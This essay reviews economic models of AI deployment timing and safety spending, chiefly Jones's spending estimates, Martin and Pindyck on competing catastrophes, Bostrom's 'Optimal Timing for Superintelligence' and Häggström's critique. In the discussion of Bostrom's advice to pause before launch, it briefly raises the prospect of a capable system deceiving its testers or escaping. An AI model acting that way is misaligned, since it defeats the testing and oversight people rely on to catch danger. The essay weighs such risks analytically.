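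Houlden changes Jones's first model in a similar direction. He lets consumption grow by 2% a year while the AI is off, and spreads the risk over time. With γ at 1.01, growth of 10% under AI and a risk of 1% a year, these changes reduce the optimal length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. People gain less from the AI when they can also get richer without it.

He then considers a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. He finds that the pause raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause increases the value of the future by 3.27%, and in other cases it lowers it by around 0.4%.

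Houlden's results for longer pauses are less reliable. He originally found that the best length for a pause was usually zero. In August 2025 he reported that his code had searched for the best result only among nearby options, and that the corrected code found worthwhile pauses. The original finding is therefore not good evidence against a long delay. His model also includes the danger of waiting only in the discount rate, which applies both before and after people start using the AI. It therefore leaves out the main benefit that the escape argument claims for AI, ending the danger.

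### How much to spend on making AI safer

Besides choosing when to use AI, people can pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much they should spend. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of its people. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as that disease.

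An estimate based on the value of life is even higher. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per person of $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of income. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and the right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

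In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending a full year's GDP on research would eliminate a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could eliminate more than half. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which by his formula lowers the risk to about 0.67%. In the United States, this would cost around $5 trillion a year, or two-thirds of current federal spending.

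Jones varies the assumptions at random within wide ranges and finds that the best amount averages more than 8% of GDP and is at least 1% in most cases. These figures count only the interests of people alive now. In an earlier draft, Jones (2025) also changed one assumption at a time, and the best amount stayed above 5% in every case he tried. For example, it is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%.

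The least certain number is how much safety the money would buy. If spending a year's GDP eliminated only a tenth of the risk that research can reduce, the best amount to spend in the main example would be zero. Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below a tenth, and it probably varies with the amount spent. The first few billion dollars could pay for obvious tests that companies have neglected, while the last trillion might add very little safety because there are too few trained researchers. Jones's results are a better argument for spending much more than for spending any particular share of GDP.

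Growiec and Prettner get even larger numbers. With log utility, a 3% discount rate and 30% annual growth, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, consumption would return to its original level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. They also cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely risen since, but for comparison, 1% of American GDP is more than $300 billion a year.

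### Why several catastrophes need one budget

A government could be making a mistake if it applied these calculations separately to other dangers, such as pandemics, climate change and a debt crisis, and paid for each program whose benefit exceeded its cost. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck explain why in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). Preventing one catastrophe changes how much it is worth to prevent the others, so society has to choose among the programs together.

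In their main model, each catastrophe destroys a fraction of consumption, and society can prevent it by giving up a fixed share of consumption forever. Let wᵢ be the largest share that society would pay to prevent catastrophe i alone, and w the largest share it would pay to prevent a whole group of them. When γ isn't 1, these are related by

(1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 = Σ[(1 − wᵢ)^(1−γ) − 1]

where Σ means the sum over all the catastrophes in the group.

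Suppose, using invented figures, that γ is 2 and there are two equally bad catastrophes. Society would pay up to 30% of consumption to prevent either one alone, and preventing each costs 25%, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the formula gives a w of 46% for the pair, not the 60% that adding the two would give. Once society has prevented one catastrophe, it would pay only 23% to prevent the other, less than the 25% cost. It should therefore prevent one and accept the risk of the other.

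| Policy | Welfare gain, as a permanent rise in consumption |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 0% |
| Prevent one | 7.1% |
| Prevent both | 4.5% |

The second program is worth less because the first makes people richer in the future, and richer people suffer less from losing a given percentage of consumption when γ is above 1. The effect is small if the programs are cheap and the catastrophes are minor. It matters most for programs that would cost much of national income, such as those Jones considers.

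A debt crisis or a failed harvest fits this model reasonably well, because people lose part of their income and carry on. Extinction doesn't, because no one survives to live on a lower income. We also can't treat it as a 100% loss of consumption. With γ above 1, the usual utility function falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so even a tiny chance of such a loss would seem to justify giving up almost everything to avoid it. Jones therefore gives death a utility of zero and uses the value of life to measure how much better it is to be alive.

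Extinction risks also affect each other in the opposite way, since removing one makes it more valuable to remove another. Suppose that humanity faces two independent dangers, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone, so its chance of survival is 25%. Removing one danger raises that chance to 50%, and removing the other as well raises it to 100%, so the first removal adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 50. The second adds more because people who survive one danger benefit only if they also survive the other.

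This interaction is slight when the risks are smaller. On Ord's figures of 10% for AI and about 7% for everything else, removing the AI risk adds 9.3 points to the chance of survival if the other dangers remain and 10 points if they are gone. The cost of prevention matters more, because a country that gives up a quarter of its consumption to prevent an economic collapse has less left for AI safety, and each further sacrifice hurts more. If it can afford only one large program, it has to compare an economic collapse, which people would live through, with extinction.

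## The best timing for people alive today

Jones's limits on acceptable risk rise steeply if AI makes people live longer. Bostrom (2026) bases his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on longer lives. He asks when people should launch a superintelligence if they count only the interests of those already alive. In his models, the best choice is often to launch it soon, even at a high risk of extinction.

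### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers do. A patient with severe heart disease has only a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk adds up over time. An operation might kill the patient at once or give them many healthy years.

The fatal condition in this comparison is ordinary human mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. His argument would work just as well if the environment and public finances were healthy, so it doesn't support the claim that a collapse is coming.

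Bostrom thinks existential risk from other new technologies will probably grow, and that a well-designed superintelligence could help prevent wars and stop new bioweapons. But these dangers have little effect on his results, because ordinary death is far more common. His models assume that 2.5% of people die each year. An extra 0.1% yearly risk of extinction would raise a person's yearly risk of death only to 2.6%.

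In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never build it. They have 40 years left on average without it. If it works, everyone has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If p is the chance that it immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

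These averages assume that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit would still be 77%. But the other nine would gain no years, so any risk would lower their life expectancy.

### How long to wait for safer AI

People can also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Let m be the share of people who die each year before the launch, m′ the share who die each year after a successful one, and λ the proportional rate at which safety work reduces p. Waiting a little longer lowers the risk by λp per year. But a share m of people die each year, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. The survivors also enjoy a year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of a long one, or m′. People should therefore wait as long as

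λp + m′ > m(1 − p)

and launch when

p = (m − m′)/(m + λ)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, λ is about 0.105 and people should launch once p falls to 18.6%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that takes 9.4 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for different starting risks:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
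| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The best wait is longest when the initial risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily. A long wait is unnecessary if safety work reduces the risk quickly, and waiting helps little if progress is very slow.

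The exact length of life after the launch hardly changes the risk at which people would launch. If they lived a million years after it instead of 1,400, that risk would be 19.2% instead of 18.6%.

The assumed death rate matters much more. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population each year and less than a third of the 2.5% in the model. The model also applies the same death rate at every age, so everyone always has an average of 40 years left, whereas most real deaths come late in life. It therefore overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. With a death rate of 1%, which is closer to what people now alive will face over the next two decades, the same formula gives a wait of about 17 years instead of 9.4.

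### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. With a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as this year. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people already expect are worth 18. In the choice between now and never, the highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 97%, the most striking number in the paper, to 44%.

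Bostrom next supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, which brings the best launch date forward again. The effect is limited because people can enjoy the better life only if they survive the launch. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34%. At a risk of 50%, the best launch date would still be about three and a half years away.

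A large improvement in quality of life can also reverse the effect of discounting, so that a higher discount rate favors an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for a much better life.

Finally, people may value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this with a risk aversion γ of 0.26, a typical figure from research on health choices. At that value, doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. This γ applies to years of life, so it isn't comparable with the values of 1.5 or 2 that economists use for consumption.

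The following waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show the effect of adding each assumption to the ones above it:

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
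| Life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait | 27.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes don't overturn the basic result. When safety improves by 10% a year, they shift the best launch date by only a few years. But when it improves by 1% a year, the recommendations for a 50% risk range from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the risk from superintelligence, so the models can't show that a short delay is best.

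### Priority to the worst off

The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait under the basic formula is about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with sixty. Poor people may prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain.

Some ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, because the interests of the old, the sick and the poor would count for more. He notes that poor countries have a lower average remaining life expectancy than rich ones, despite their younger populations. He gives no waiting times for this part of the argument.

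The best launch date for people alive today depends on who counts as badly off. If people who will die soon are badly off, the old deserve priority and the launch should come sooner. But if a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer, the young deserve priority. An early launch could deprive them of the years the old have already had, so on this view the best date is much later.

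Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view. He suggests that people may see little value in extra years after seventy because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up no more than one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that many old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

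Another weakness of the argument about the poor is that they gain from an early launch only if they can get the treatments, and new medicines often reach poor countries late. A government that gave priority to the worst off would have to secure access for them before citing their interests as a reason to hurry.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate and that people could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom then divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, they have built a system that is ready to launch, and they can test it directly and use it to help with safety work.

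He expects very fast progress in the first weeks or months of the second phase, fairly fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year at first, then by 25%, and eventually by only 2%. If the fastest period lasts three months and the next one a year, a risk of 20% would fall to about 11% in those fifteen months. If it fell by 5% a year, as in some of his scenarios for the first phase, it would only fall to about 19% in the same time.

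This leads to his advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly, then pausing before using it at full scale. The best pause in these scenarios often lasts months or a few years. If people can also shorten the first phase, doing so is often best. In one case, the system is due in five years, and the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

The advice depends on the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects near the end. Researchers will certainly learn things from the finished system that they couldn't learn earlier. But a system capable enough to be worth launching may also be able to deceive its testers or escape. Companies will also have the strongest commercial reasons to skip the pause when it is most useful. Someone who expects the pause to fail shouldn't follow the advice to hurry toward it.

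Bostrom also considers testing systems before launch. In his model, the initial risk has an equal chance of being any of seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. A system with a risk of 80% fails a test 80% of the time. If the first system passed a test immediately, the average estimate would drop from 50% to about 20%. People should launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. The tests help only if the people in charge will act on the results.

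The best length for a pause also depends on conditions during it. If nearly finished AI systems helped people make bioweapons or start wars, more people would die while waiting, so the pause should be shorter. Medical progress would have the opposite effect. Suppose that in five years a treatment reduced age-related decline by 90%. Waiting fifty years to launch superintelligence would then expose people to about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Narrow AI tools that helped develop such a treatment could therefore strengthen the case for delaying superintelligence.

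### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. Regulators might demand paperwork that slows useful applications without making dangerous systems safer. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programs with less public oversight. A pause could also cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, which would especially worry anyone who already fears economic collapse.

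He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up, but the lead may be only a few months. A government ban could last longer but might become permanent, and a strict worldwide ban might require oppressive enforcement. He also considers a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers are idle.

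These are reasonable warnings, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely the failures are or include them in his calculations of the best date. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Killing some people to save the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says that p can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader objected that, under the simplest model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. The arithmetic is correct, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people have now. Most people would find that trade horrifying, but it would at least leave survivors who could have children, whereas a 97% chance of extinction would probably leave no one.

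Bostrom replied that the model only identifies when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he doesn't claim a 97% risk is acceptable. The later models account for other factors, such as the diminishing value of extra years. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. A lottery also leaves winners and losers with very unequal lives, even though it gives everyone an equal chance.

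The reply answers the charge that Bostrom recommends accepting a 97% risk, but the objection also applies to smaller risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%. Deliberately killing 32% of people to give the others long lives would also be monstrous. The distinction between killing and allowing deaths is less convincing here, because a company that launches a system it believes has a 32% chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology progress.

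### What existing people want

Many people alive today care about their children's future and humanity's survival as well as their own lifespans. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people might accept an earlier launch to save their grandparents.

That argument doesn't cover a wish for humanity to survive. Bostrom accepted in the discussion of his paper that people have such wishes, but thought they belonged in a separate analysis. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on present citizens than on future generations. But people can care less about future generations than about those alive today and still care whether there are any.

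Even a limited concern for later generations can change the best date a great deal. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, the best wait in the timing model is about 9 years, when the risk would be 32%. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16%.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that most people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables. He thinks the average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his guess is plausible.

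Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, but whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he considers too strict. His proposal would still let a majority risk the lives of a minority, but that is easier to defend than letting one company do it.

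Häggström's harshest criticism is that Bostrom's focus on existing people works as a "deniability clause". Readers may conclude that they should hurry, while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole truth about ethics, and that philosophers learn from working out what different views imply. He states the restriction to existing people in the paper's title and repeats it in the conclusion, so he isn't hiding it. But the surgery comparison and the advice to be "swift to harbor" are easy to quote without the restriction, and Häggström has reason to worry about how policymakers will use them.

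### If future generations count

Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. Bostrom is better known for exploring the impersonal view, especially in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He now summarizes that paper as showing that even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk.

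Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years if it survives the arrival of superintelligence. Raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of flourishing, while a ten-year delay loses only ten years. On this view, a small gain in safety outweighs any delay that people are likely to consider, provided the delay doesn't add more risk than it removes.

The earlier rule for humanity's survival, to launch when p = δ/(δ + λ), is almost the same as the rule for people alive today. The person-affecting formula just replaces δ, the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, with the yearly rate of ordinary deaths, which is far higher. With δ at 0.1%, and Bostrom's figures for life expectancy without discounting, the results are:

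| Risk from AI now | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | None | None |
| 15% | 10% | None | 26 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 170 years |

In the last row, launching at once gives humanity a 50% chance of survival, and waiting 170 years gives it about 77%. But without some other way to extend life, everyone alive today would die during that wait. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore still give opposite advice about how fast to develop it.

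Counting future generations doesn't always favor delay. In the first row, an immediate launch is best on both views, because safety improves too slowly to make up for the other dangers. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) took the survival of humanity as the aim and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

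Someone who accepts the escape argument could reach Bostrom's short waiting times without counting ordinary deaths only if they expected a very dangerous future. In the third row, the wait that is best for humanity's survival falls to nine years only if the risk of extinction from other causes reaches about 2.4% a year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 9% chance of lasting another century without superintelligence.
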